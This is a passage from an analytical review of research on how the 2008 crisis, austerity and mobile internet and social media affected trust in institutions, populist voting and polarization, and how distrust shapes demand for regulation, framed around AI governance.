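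This observation is important to the claim about AI, but it is weaker evidence than the historical averages because it describes only one worldwide episode. The euro crisis, large arrivals of refugees in Europe and the spread of social media also occurred in the following decade. Any of these could have kept far-right voting high after the effect of the bank failures had faded. The 2008 crisis may also have had lasting effects through the decisions that followed it, such as cuts in public services.

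### Which institutions Europeans stopped trusting

Unlike most of the research on factory jobs, the research on Europe after 2008 measures trust directly. *The European Trust Crisis and the Rise of Populism* (Algan, Guriev and colleagues, 2017) combines regional unemployment figures with the European Social Survey, which asks people every two years how much they trust various institutions. The survey data it uses cover 24 countries from 2002 to 2014. Unemployment across the European Union rose from 7% in 2007 to 11% in 2013, but unevenly. In the average Spanish region it rose from 8% to 26%, while in Germany it soon returned to its pre-crisis level.

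The table converts their results to a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the change in trust associated with a 5-point rise in a region's unemployment. One compares all regions, and the other compares regions only with others in the same part of Europe (north, south, east or centre). An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Trust in | Average up to 2008 | Average, 2010–2014 | Change with unemployment, all regions | Change with unemployment, same part of Europe |
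|---|---|---|---|---|
| National parliament | 45 | 42 | −3.4 | −1.5 |
| Politicians | 35 | 33 | −2.9 | −1.5 |
| Legal system | 50 | 50 | −2.2 | −0.6* |
| Police | 59 | 61 | −0.2* | +0.6* |
| European Parliament | 46 | 42 | −1.7 | −0.3* |
| United Nations | 53 | 51 | −0.1* | +0.2* |
| Other people | 49 | 50 | −0.9 | −0.5* |

People lost trust in the institutions that make economic policy. Trust in parliaments and politicians fell where unemployment rose, even within the same part of Europe. Trust in the legal system fell in the south and rose a little in the core countries around Germany, so the average did not change. Trust in the police rose slightly. Unemployment had no clear link with trust in the United Nations, so Algan and colleagues conclude that people in hard-hit regions resented the EU specifically, not international bodies in general. Trust in the European Parliament, which now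 helps write the EU's rules on AI, fell from 51 to 37 in the south.

The effect on trust was small in most regions. A 5-point rise in unemployment is associated with a fall of 1.5 to 3.4 points in trust in parliament, which has a standard deviation of about 11 points across regions and years. But Spain's unemployment rose by 18 points, which would imply a fall in trust of roughly 5 to 12 points if the relationship held for so large a rise. The averages may also understate the damage, because the latest survey rounds do not include Greece or Italy. The table has no row for regulators or the civil service, so it gives only indirect evidence of how the crisis affected trust in bodies that would enforce AI rules.

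Foster and Frieden (2017) reached a similar conclusion in *Crisis of Trust*, using more than 600,000 responses to a different survey, the Eurobarometer, from 2004 to 2015. Economic factors explained much of the variation in trust between countries and over time, and people with more education and skills were more trusting. Algan and colleagues likewise found that unemployment was more strongly linked to distrust among people without a degree. Older people lost more trust than the young, although the young lost more jobs, so personal hardship cannot be the only cause.

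#### From lost jobs to populist votes

In the same regions, each percentage-point rise in unemployment went with about one extra percentage point of the vote for populist parties. The rise in unemployment mattered rather than its level, so a region where unemployment had always been 12% may have been calmer than one where it had jumped from 4% to 10%. Without the hardest-hit quarter of regions, the estimated effect on votes for anti-establishment parties of all kinds halved and was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a mild downturn does little political harm.

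To test whether unemployment caused the change in votes, Algan and colleagues used the share of construction in each region's economy before the crisis as an instrument. Regions that had built the most houses in the boom lost the most jobs when it ended. The unemployment predicted by construction had an even larger effect. In their main estimates, each additional point raised the anti-establishment vote by 2 to 4 points. It also predicted distrust of national and European institutions. Construction could have affected politics in other ways, such as by attracting migrant workers, but adjusting for migration and education made little difference, and construction-heavy regions had not favoured these parties before the crisis. The researchers accept that regions' construction shares were not truly random.

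On average, voters in hard-hit regions did not place themselves further to the left or right than before. In central, northern and eastern Europe, they became less likely to feel close to any party. This looks more like a loss of confidence in the established parties than ideological polarization among voters. The study did not measure hostility towards the other side's supporters.

#### Whether trust returned with the jobs

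If unemployment lowered trust, recovery might restore it. Algan and colleagues found that trust in institutions responds much more to short-term economic changes than trust between people does. They relate this to earlier work by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who studied how the 2008–09 crisis affected trust in the financial system across American states. The economist Francesco Giavazzi (2017), commenting on the European study, called its findings good news because Europe's economy was recovering.

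The study could not test this because its trust data end in 2014, when unemployment was still high in much of southern Europe. In Greece, trust in government has since stayed below its earlier level, although the economy has improved. One possible reason is that people feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, as Algan and colleagues note from research on well-being. A region that loses 10,000 jobs and later regains them may therefore end up with less trust than it had at the start.

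### Welfare cuts and the Brexit vote

Many governments responded to the crisis with *austerity*, meaning spending cuts and tax rises intended to reduce a deficit. *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2018) estimates the political effect of the large cuts that a Conservative-led coalition began in Britain in 2010. Between 2010 and 2015, spending per person by the local districts that run most welfare programmes fell by 23% after inflation, with cuts ranging from 6% to 46% across districts.

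Fetzer first compared districts' votes for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), whose central aim was to leave the EU, before and after the cuts. In a district with an average cut, UKIP's share was about 3.6 points higher in the 2014 European election than it would have been without the cuts, and 11.6 points higher in the last local elections before the referendum. Because districts that voted for UKIP also tended to vote Leave, he calculated that the Leave vote could have been up to 9.5 points lower without austerity. Leave won with 52%, so a shift of about two points would have reversed the result.

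The poorest districts lost the most from the austerity cuts because they had the most people on benefits to begin with, as Fetzer (2018) explains in *Had austerity not happened*. Anything else that changed in poor districts after 2010 could therefore look like an effect of the cuts. Fetzer therefore followed the same people from 2009 to 2015 in a survey of about 40,000 households. When a benefit reform took effect, such as the cut in housing support for social tenants whom officials judged to have a spare bedroom, the people it affected became more likely to support UKIP. They also became more likely to say that public officials do not care, that they have no say in government and that their vote makes no difference.

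These answers reflect institutional trust more closely than votes do, and their timing makes it harder to attribute them to an outlook the person already had. They are the best evidence from individuals that a government's handling of a crisis can damage people's confidence in it. Still, the abstract of the published version, *Did austerity cause Brexit?* (Fetzer, 2019), describes the results as a "significant association", while the working paper said "strongly and causally associated".

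#### Disputes over the estimate

Critics have concentrated on the step from UKIP votes to the referendum. In The Independent's *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof*, two political science doctoral students argue that UKIP sympathisers had existed all along, and that the party grew because it campaigned harder among them and received more media attention. They also point out that the cuts directly hit only about a tenth of the population, who were 7% more likely to favour leaving. If that means seven percentage points, the direct effect on the national result was about 0.7 points, too little to change the outcome.

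Fetzer (2019), in *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit*, replied that he found no sign of UKIP shifting its local candidates towards areas hit by austerity, though he called the data imperfect and the question worth more study. He attributed 6 to 11 points of the vote to austerity. For a figure that high to be right, the cuts must also have swayed many people who lost no benefits themselves. This is possible, since Chinese imports changed the votes of public employees and service workers as well as factory workers, but the individual survey results do not establish it.

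The political scientist Robert Ford raised another objection, showing that UKIP did best among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. Fetzer found in the same data that such voters were a small minority even within UKIP. About 6% of UKIP supporters wanted much deeper cuts, compared with 1.6% of other voters, while around half of UKIP supporters thought the cuts had already gone too far. His reply convincingly shows that UKIP supporters could have resented austerity, but not that they chose the party for that reason.

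### The crisis or the policy response

If the harm comes mainly from how governments respond, a shock need not weaken a country's institutions as much as the 2008 crisis did. The timing in Britain supports this. UKIP's support grew in areas with many low-skilled workers only after 2010, although the banks had failed two years earlier and factories had been closing for much longer. Fetzer also found that the number of benefit claimants had been rising steadily in places exposed to Chinese imports until the cuts interrupted the trend. Austerity therefore reduced benefits that had been partly making up for the earlier shock.

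Algan and colleagues attribute some of the same votes to the crisis itself. Across 379 British districts, each extra point of unemployment after the crash was associated with a Leave vote 4 to 5.5 points higher. When they used construction as an instrument for unemployment, the estimate rose to between 12 and 17 points. That is too large to take at face value. Unemployment rose by about 2 points in the average district, so the crisis would account for 24 to 34 points of the Leave vote. The construction measure probably also picked up other features of Leave-voting districts. Many of the same places had both job losses and welfare cuts, so adding the two studies' estimates would count some voters twice.

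Historical research on Germany links both the banking crisis and austerity to support for the Nazis. Doerr and colleagues compared places within the same German state, so differences in austerity between states cannot explain the effect they found from Danatbank's failure. Fetzer cites work by Gregori Galofré-Vilà and co-authors that links local exposure to austerity with votes for the Nazis. But he also cites two studies, by Alberto Alesina and co-authors and by Eric Arias and David Stasavage, that found no political damage to governments from austerity. He argues that his data on individuals can address problems with national election results. This is a fair point about method, but it does not show that his British result holds generally.

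In Hungary, the harm came through household debt. Many families had borrowed in foreign currencies, so when the Hungarian forint fell, they owed more in forints. For a hypothetical family that owed 50,000 Swiss francs, a rise in the franc from 150 to 200 forints would increase the debt from 7.5 million to 10 million forints, with no change in wages. According to Doerr and colleagues, Győző Gyöngyösi and Emil Verner (2022) found that the currency crisis increased votes for a far-right party that promised mortgage relief. Doerr and colleagues call this "pocketbook voting". On that reading, the debtors wanted help with their loans and may not have lost faith in institutions. A mainstream party that offered the same relief might then have kept some of their votes.

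How a government divides the losses may matter as much as their total size. Britain's coalition protected state pensions while it froze or cut most benefits for people of working age, and Fetzer calls this a political choice. But the crisis had left a large deficit, so almost any government would have made some savings. Fetzer's estimates compare the actual cuts with no cuts, so they cannot show how Britain would have voted if the cuts had been milder or had fallen on different people.

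## Social media, mobile internet and political attitudes

Mobile phone companies brought fast internet to some regions years before others, so researchers can compare places much as they did with Chinese imports and bank failures. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) is the largest such comparison. It combines maps of third-generation (3G) mobile coverage with Gallup World Poll interviews of 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. 3G was the first mobile technology that let people browse the web freely and share videos from a phone. The study measures the effect of mobile internet as a whole, not of social media alone, but the two overlap heavily. By 2017, 93% of active social media users accessed social media on mobile devices.

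### How the spread of 3G reveals its effect

Gallup asked people whether they had confidence in the national government, in the courts and in the honesty of elections, and whether corruption was widespread in their government. These questions come much closer to institutional trust than votes do. Guriev and colleagues related the answers to coverage with an equation of this form:

approval = *g* × (share of the region's people with 3G coverage) + regional average + yearly average + adjustment for income, unemployment and personal characteristics

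The regional average removes lasting differences between places, and the yearly average removes changes that affected the whole world. The number *g* measures whether approval changed more in regions where coverage grew faster. For confidence in the national government, *g* was −0.063. Coverage grew by 39 percentage points in the average region over the decade, so confidence fell by 0.063 × 39, or about 2.5 points, from an average of 51%. Among rural residents, it fell by 3.5 points. The share of people who thought their government corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77%.

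Guriev and colleagues calculate that the decade's growth in mobile internet coverage lowered their combined measure of government approval by as much as a 2.2-percentage-point rise in national unemployment would. This is a real loss, but small compared with the effects of the shock to southern Europe after 2008, when unemployment in the average Spanish region rose by 18 percentage points.

Companies might have built 3G networks first in regions where people were already losing confidence. To check this, the researchers looked at regions where coverage jumped by more than 50 points within a year. Approval fell after the jump and had not been falling before it. Approval did not fall after the arrival of older 2G networks, which carry calls and texts but very little of the web, so building phone masts does not explain the result. Nor did 3G change confidence in the local police, whose work people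 can observe without the internet. When the researchers compared only regions of the same country in the same year, the effect shrank but mostly remained statistically significant.

Guriev and colleagues also used lightning as an instrument for 3G coverage. Lightning strikes damage mobile equipment and so slow its spread, especially in poorer countries, where companies are less able to afford protection. The part of 3G coverage that lightning predicts also lowered approval, and in poorer countries the estimated effect was more than twice as large as in the simple comparison. The researchers suggest that people in lightning-prone regions knew less about politics beforehand and so had more to learn, or that errors in the coverage maps made the simple estimate too small. The effect has the same direction in each test, but its size remains uncertain.

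### Censorship and corruption

The effect of 3G on government approval varied widely between countries. Where governments censored the internet, 3G had no effect on approval, although it brought people online there too. The content people found must therefore have mattered, not just having a connected phone. Where the internet was free but the government controlled newspapers and television, approval fell more than average, probably because people had no other source of independent news.

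To test whether the effect depended on how well a country was governed, Guriev and colleagues ranked 104 countries by how much space the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, gave to corruption in its reports on each one. They divided the countries into 13 groups of eight. In the least corrupt group (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom), approval *rose* as 3G spread. When the researchers shuffled the ranking at random 500 times, such a result almost never occurred. The increase also held when they added the next five countries to the group, but adding the United States, ranked 14th, reduced the effect to zero.

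The internet also made people's views of corruption more accurate. In regions with full 3G coverage, an increase of one standard deviation in reported corruption incidents lowered the share of people who thought their government was clean by 2.9 percentage points. In regions without 3G, the drop was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The link was strongest in countries with relatively little corruption, where each scandal was bigger news. The pattern was similar for the Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies. People in countries with more of these companies were more likely to think their government was corrupt, especially where they had 3G.

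### Whether the lost trust was damage

Much of this looks like people learning which governments did not deserve their trust. A ministry that takes bribes was no better at enforcing rules before the public found out, and exposure might even improve it if voters then elect someone who stops the bribery.

But information alone does not easily explain why approval fell on average. If people's earlier beliefs had been about right, pleasant surprises should have roughly balanced unpleasant ones. Guriev and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Established media may have given people too rosy a picture of their governments, which the internet then corrected. Or social media may spread mostly negative stories, however good the government is, and people may not allow for this. The researchers had no data on false stories that could show whether the internet had made people's views more accurate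 or less. Their case studies include both a 2017 YouTube documentary that exposed the corruption of Russia's former prime minister, Dmitry Medvedev, and the false stories that circulated on WhatsApp during Jair Bolsonaro's 2018 presidential campaign in Brazil.

European elections provide some evidence that mobile internet did more than inform voters about corruption. The study covered 102 parliamentary elections in 33 countries between 2007 and 2018. In an average district, the growth of 3G from 2008 to 2017 reduced the governing party's vote share by 4.7 percentage points. Right-wing populists gained 4.6 points and left-wing populists 3.6, while other opposition parties gained nothing. Voters who had only learned that the government was corrupt could have turned to any opposition party, so something else must have favoured the populists. Populists who were themselves in government also lost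 votes when 3G arrived, which suggests that the technology reduces support for whichever party is in power.

American evidence that social media does damage by spreading false beliefs widely is weak. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans, one during the 2020 election and one during the COVID-19 pandemic, and combined surveys with records of their online activity. Use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram was not associated with a significant decline in their ability to tell true claims from false ones. This result is an average, so a small group could still have absorbed a great deal of misinformation.

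For AI governance, the differences between countries matter more than the worldwide average. Mobile internet raised approval of government in a group of countries that includes four European Union members, Britain and Japan. In Europe as a whole, approval fell only among rural residents. Mobile internet therefore does not seem to have caused a general loss of confidence in the governments that now write many of the AI rules, although it did help the populist parties that oppose them.

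### Established and emerging democracies

A systematic review of 496 articles from the wider literature, covering research up to September 2021, classified 354 associations between digital media and political outcomes as good or bad for democracy. The large majority of associations with trust in institutions were bad, as were most of those with polarization, populism and hate. Associations with political participation were mostly good, and the evidence on political knowledge leaned the same way.

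The good associations came mainly from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the bad ones mainly from Europe and the United States. This split partly reflects what researchers chose to study in each place. It also reflects a problem of interpretation, since a loss of trust in government threatens an established democracy but may be a step towards freedom under an authoritarian regime. The reviewers left readers to judge such cases.

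The split may not contradict the 3G study, which found gains in approval in several of the oldest democracies, because the review counts the direction of each result and ignores its size. A tiny correlation in a survey of students therefore counts as much as a large natural experiment. Only 24 of the articles support causal conclusions. The reviewers also found few null results and wondered whether researchers had left some unpublished. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations. The large experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which did register their plans and mostly found no effect on attitudes, appeared after the review's cut-off date.

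### Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Before the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change what consenting users saw or to pay them to stay away. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested replacing the feed that an algorithm selects and orders with one that shows the newest posts first. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes two further experiments. One removed reshared posts, and the other reduced posts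 from politically like-minded sources.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. They assigned the feeds at random, so some users switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and others kept the feed they already had.

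The table sets these experiments beside an earlier one, from 2018, whose results Allcott and colleagues report for comparison. SD stands for standard deviation.

| Change | Period | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook deactivated | 4 weeks before the 2018 midterm elections | Ideological polarization fell by 0.10 SD; no significant change in affective polarization |
| Facebook or Instagram deactivated | 6 weeks before the 2020 election | No significant change in either kind of polarization, or in the election's perceived legitimacy |
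| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months around the 2020 election | No significant change in either kind of polarization |
| Reshared posts removed from Facebook | 2020 election campaign | No detectable change in polarization or in confidence in political institutions |
| A third fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | 3 months around the 2020 election | No measurable change in eight attitudes, including affective polarization |
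| X algorithm switched on | 7 weeks in 2023 | Opinions moved right by 0.12 SD; no change in affective polarization |
| X algorithm switched off | 7 weeks in 2023 | No significant change |

Of the experiments in the table, only the one on reshared posts reports on confidence in political institutions, and it found no effect. The others measure polarization, policy opinions or views of the election. Most of them do not contradict the 3G study, because they measured different attitudes, in one country, among people who had used the platforms for years.

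In the 2020 deactivation experiment, leaving Facebook lowered affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, with a plausible range from no reduction to 0.062 SD. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large reduction, but it is not clearly different from zero. The experiment could detect effects of about this size. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report that the same six weeks away from Facebook improved people's mood by 0.060 SD.

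Whether 0.031 SD is negligible depends on the comparison. According to research that Allcott and colleagues cite, affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, a few weeks without Facebook might undo about a year and a half of growth, or three years at the upper limit. But the total growth by 2020 would be about 0.9 SD, and even the upper limit is only 7% of that.

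People who deactivated Facebook posted less about politics and signed fewer petitions, though they were as likely to vote. They knew less about recent news. They were also less likely to believe three false stories, including one that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast in the election, but the change in their overall ability to spot misinformation was not statistically significant. People seem to have been getting both news and falsehoods from Facebook, and losing both at once may have left their attitudes about the same.

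The sample limits how widely these results apply. Meta showed Facebook invitations to 10.6 million people, and fewer than one in 500 ended up in the main sample. People who would give up Facebook for $150 may not be those whom it affects most. Iyer also quotes Michael Wagner, the project's appointed academic observer, as saying that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Wagner nevertheless called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, and Meta could not block publication.

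### Switching the algorithm on and off

On X, the effect depended on which way people switched. When the experiment began, 24% of participants were using the chronological feed. Among them, those who moved to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 points more likely than those who stayed to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (25% versus 20%), for example because they thought the investigations violated the rule of law. This last result is the closest the experiment comes to measuring institutional trust, since it concerns whether people accept the work of prosecutors.

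None of these opinions changed among people who switched the algorithm off. Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, while posts from news organizations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists it had shown them. If they later return to a chronological feed, they will still see posts from these activists, because that feed consists of posts from accounts the user follows.

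If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds came too late to detect the algorithm's effect, because participants had already built their networks with its help. This explanation plausibly reconciles the two findings, but it has weaknesses. The result for switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 people who had deliberately avoided it, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Most of the change occurred among Republicans and independents. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has strong political views, although an earlier study found that the platform's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before he bought the company.

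The reconciliation does not explain affective polarization, which did not change in either direction. Someone can move to the right on Ukraine without disliking Democrats more. Gauthier and colleagues point out that dislike of the other party may be too rigid to change in seven weeks.

Feeds designed to reduce hostility can lower it slightly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several other ways of ordering posts and found that, taken together, they lowered affective polarization by 0.027 SD and raised people's trust in one another by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Adding posts from a politically balanced set of news sources worked about as well as promoting compassionate posts and demoting toxic ones. These results do not show how much the platforms' ordinary algorithms have added to hostility over the years.

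### What individual experiments can miss

Critics of social media are mostly concerned with its effect on society as a whole, which is different from what an experiment on a few thousand people measures. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, sets out the difference for teenage mental health, and his reasoning applies equally to politics. He separates the effect of quitting from that of joining, and a few weeks of change from years of it. He gives most weight to scale. When one person quits, her friends, her newspaper and her member of Congress all carry on as before. Two quantities are then easy to confuse:

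effect on one person = her attitude when everyone uses social media − her attitude when only she does not

effect on society = her attitude when everyone uses it − her attitude when nobody does

In an invented example, a woman's hostility to the other party is 60 on a 100-point scale. If she leaves Facebook, it falls only to 59, because she still hears the same arguments from her brother and television presenters who look for stories online. If social media had never existed, it would be 50. Even a perfectly run experiment on leaving Facebook would therefore measure an effect of 1 point, when social media's effect on society is 10 points.

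*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide experiment in which Facebook told users how many others had voted and let them announce that they had voted. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends. Counting only the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

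Bak-Coleman and colleagues also object to inferring the effect of using a platform from the effect of leaving it. They compare this to asking long-time users of a language-learning app to stop for a week. The users would forget very little, but that would not show that the app had taught them little. The asymmetry on X is a real example of this problem.

These arguments show that a null result in an individual experiment is compatible with a large effect on society, but not that such an effect exists. Influences between people can also cancel out, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge, which would make the effect on society smaller than the individual one or even reverse its sign. Someone who dismisses every null experiment on these grounds still needs positive evidence from elsewhere.

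Comparisons between regions can capture some of the influence that experiments on individuals leave out. When 3G reached a region, it also reached people's friends, local journalists and politicians, so the estimates of Guriev and colleagues include much of that influence. They also measure the effect of gaining access over years. This may be why their study found lower confidence in government while short American experiments found little change in attitudes, although differences in the questions and countries could also explain this. Like the trade studies, their study still misses nationwide changes.

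### Polarization by age, country and date

The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro reported in 2017 that polarization had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those aged 18 to 39, although older people were much less likely to use the internet or social media. This is evidence against social media being the main cause of polarization, because if it were, the heaviest users should have polarized fastest. The 3G study found a similar age pattern in government approval, which fell less among the young.

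Felton's point about scale weakens the argument from age, because an older man who has never opened Facebook may still watch cable programmes that take their topics from it. But the point does not apply to comparisons between countries, where almost everyone went online. Boxell and his co-authors later compared 12 wealthy democracies over four decades and found that affective polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. Social media reached all of them, so it cannot be enough by itself to divide a society. It might still have deepened divisions that the party system or the news media had already created, as in the United States.

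Most of the experiments come from that one unusual country. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) argues that their results probably depend on where researchers run them. A deactivation experiment during France's 2022 presidential election found that leaving Facebook made people happier but less informed about politics, and had no overall effect on polarization. In a much broader test now under way, *Testing the Causal Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe* (2025), Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks. They scheduled data collection throughout 2026 and have withheld their pilot results so that others can try to predict the outcome. The four main outcomes include attitudes to other social groups and exposure to hostility online, but not trust in government. Two weeks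 is also shorter than any experiment in the table, so a null result would not rule out long-term effects.

Public opinion is less divided than the research. *Americans Are Negative About Social Media's Impact on Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans said in 2026 that social media was harming their democracy, and that views in many other countries had become significantly more negative. *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy* (Fagan, 2026) adds that most people think social media leads to manipulation and division, but also that it informs people and gives them a voice in politics. These beliefs may affect people's trust in platforms and in the governments that oversee them, but they are not evidence that the platforms have harmed democracy.

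Much of the change in American political attitudes also seems to have come before social media was widespread. If affective polarization grew steadily from 1978, about two-thirds of the growth up to 2020 came before Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. Trust in the federal government fell steeply between 2004 and 2007, when the world had only four mobile broadband subscriptions per 100 people. Social media may have helped keep American trust low since then, but it spread too late to explain most of that fall.

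## How distrust changes the demand for rules and compliance with them

Where a shock has lowered trust, it could either strengthen or weaken regulation. People may ask for more rules if they expect companies and strangers to behave badly, but they may also be slower to obey the government's rules or believe its warnings if they distrust it too. For example, someone who suspects food inspectors of taking bribes may still want more inspections, yet ignore the inspectors' advice about what is safe to eat.

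### Why people may want controls from a government they distrust

Countries where people distrust one another tend to regulate business more heavily. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) presents a model to explain this pattern, and in particular why people with corrupt governments want more government.

Each person in the model is either *civic* or *uncivic*, mainly because of how their family raised them. Each can then start a business, whose output is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1, or do routine work, which produces 0. A civic person's business harms nobody, but an uncivic person's business does an amount of harm *e* to the rest of society, for example through pollution or dangerous goods. Because *e* is greater than 1, this harm always exceeds the business's output.

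People then vote on whether to regulate. Under regulation, an official must approve each new business but cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones. Officials come from the same population. A civic official refuses every applicant because the possible harm is so large. An uncivic official approves anyone who pays a bribe. Civic applicants refuse to pay, while uncivic applicants pay if they expect to produce more than the bribe. The most profitable bribe is 0.5, since a higher one would drive away too many applicants.

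If α is the share of people who are civic, the net benefit to society is:

without regulation = ½ − (1 − α) × *e*

with regulation = ½ × (1 − α)² × (¾ − *e*)

In the first case everyone starts a business, average output is ½, and each uncivic owner does harm *e*. In the second, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which happens with probability (1 − α)². Half of those applicants can afford the bribe, and they produce ¾ on average. (The formulas omit a tiny bonus that the model gives to civic owners to break ties.)

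The table shows this for an invented case in which *e* is 2. The last column shows how much better off an uncivic person is than a civic one under the policy voters choose.

| Share of people who are civic | Net benefit without regulation | Net benefit with regulation | Voters choose | Personal gain from being uncivic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.50 | 0 | No regulation | None |
| 90% | +0.30 | −0.01 | No regulation | None |
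| 20% | −1.10 | −0.40 | Regulation | 0.30 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | Regulation | 0.38 |

When only 20% of people are civic, most officials are corrupt, but voters still want regulation because, as Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse." Regulation reduces society's loss from 1.10 to 0.40. It cuts the number of people who run a harmful business from 80 in every 100 to 32, because honest officials refuse everyone and the bribe that corrupt officials charge deters the least productive applicants. A complete ban would reduce the loss to zero, so voters want more control than they have.

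Regulation then discourages civic behaviour. A civic person earns nothing under regulation, because honest officials turn her down and she won't bribe the others. When the civic share is 20%, an uncivic person expects to make 0.10 from business after paying the bribe, and another 0.20 from taking bribes during his turn as an official. Families therefore have reason to raise uncivic children, and the civic share falls towards zero. When the civic share is 90%, voters choose not to regulate business, civic people do slightly better than uncivic ones, and the share rises towards 100%.

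Both outcomes are stable because a small change in the civic share does not alter how people vote or which behaviour benefits them most. In this example, the tipping point is about 73%. A shock that cut the civic share from 90% to 80% would have no lasting effect, but a cut to 70% would push the country towards heavy regulation and corruption.

Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are very strong. They justify the assumption that officials are about as honest as their fellow citizens partly with evidence from diplomats' parking tickets. The model is least convincing for countries with a clean civil service, where officials don't demand bribes that an honest business would refuse to pay. The model also reduces regulation to approving or refusing a business, whereas a rule that requires a company to test a product gives honest companies a way to comply.

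### Evidence on distrust and the demand for rules

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries, measuring distrust by the share of people who said they "can't be too careful" in dealing with others. Distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps required to open a business. After adjusting for income, education and population, their estimate implies that a country where 80% of people are wary of others requires about twice as many steps as one where 30% are. Distrust is less closely linked to rigid employment rules, partly because Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with strict rules.

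Individuals within the same country show a similar pattern. People who distrusted others, or had no confidence in major companies, were more likely to say that government should take more responsibility for providing for people. The differences were small, at 0.16 and 0.20 points respectively on a scale from 1 to 10. Distrust of civil servants made no detectable difference. In former communist countries, people were 7.8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy may sometimes be preferable if they distrusted foreign companies, and 3.2 points more likely if they distrusted the government. Distrust of officials did not reduce the wish for state control, which supports the surprising part of the model, but distrust of companies had the larger effect.

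The researchers tested whether regulation affects trust by studying the end of communism, when governments replaced near-total control of business with permits from often corrupt officials. Their model predicts that such a change in a low-trust country will increase corruption, distrust and the demand for control. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in formerly communist countries than in the OECD, and distrust of civil servants rose by 12.5 points more. Distrust of other people did not rise significantly more overall, though it did among the young compared with the old. The formerly communist countries also went through an economic collapse and a change of political system, so the episode is weak evidence that new rules would lower trust in a stable democracy.

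The cross-country evidence shows only a correlation between distrust and regulation, and Aghion and colleagues did not find a usable instrument to test for causation. A country's legal tradition affects how much it regulates, for example, but the colonists who brought the law may have brought their beliefs too. The correlation also disappears among poor countries, partly because several former communist ones had high distrust and few rules.

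A bigger problem for the claim about AI is that trust in people and trust in government seem to have opposite effects. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) combined 61 studies of political trust, which is close to what institutional trust means here. People who trusted their political institutions were somewhat *more* likely to support government action. The correlations are weak to moderate (about 0.09 for immigration policy), and 77% of the data come from surveys taken at a single time, so policy views may also influence trust.

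The two findings are compatible if people compare the government with whatever it would control. Losing trust in companies gives people more reason to want rules, while losing trust in the state gives them less reason to expect rules to help. The effect of a shock then depends on which kind of trust it damages. In Europe after 2008, unemployment lowered trust in parliaments and politicians much more than trust in other people. That alone would tend to weaken support for regulation, although anger at the banks may have strengthened it.

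### Fair procedure and willing obedience

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that believing the law is legitimate affects people's everyday obedience as much as fearing punishment does. On the podcast Common Law, he distinguished compliance, which may end when the police officer leaves, from acceptance, which continues.

Tyler argues that authorities earn legitimacy mainly through fair procedure. *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* (Tyler and Mentovich, 2023) says that people judge a procedure by whether they had a say, whether the decision-maker was neutral and consistent, and whether officials treated them with respect and seemed to mean well. In one study, people who had called the police for help reported that the problem remained unsolved in about 30% of cases, yet they judged the police mainly by how fairly officers had handled the request. Tyler and Mentovich add that surveillance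 and threats can weaken people's own reasons for obeying, which makes further surveillance necessary.

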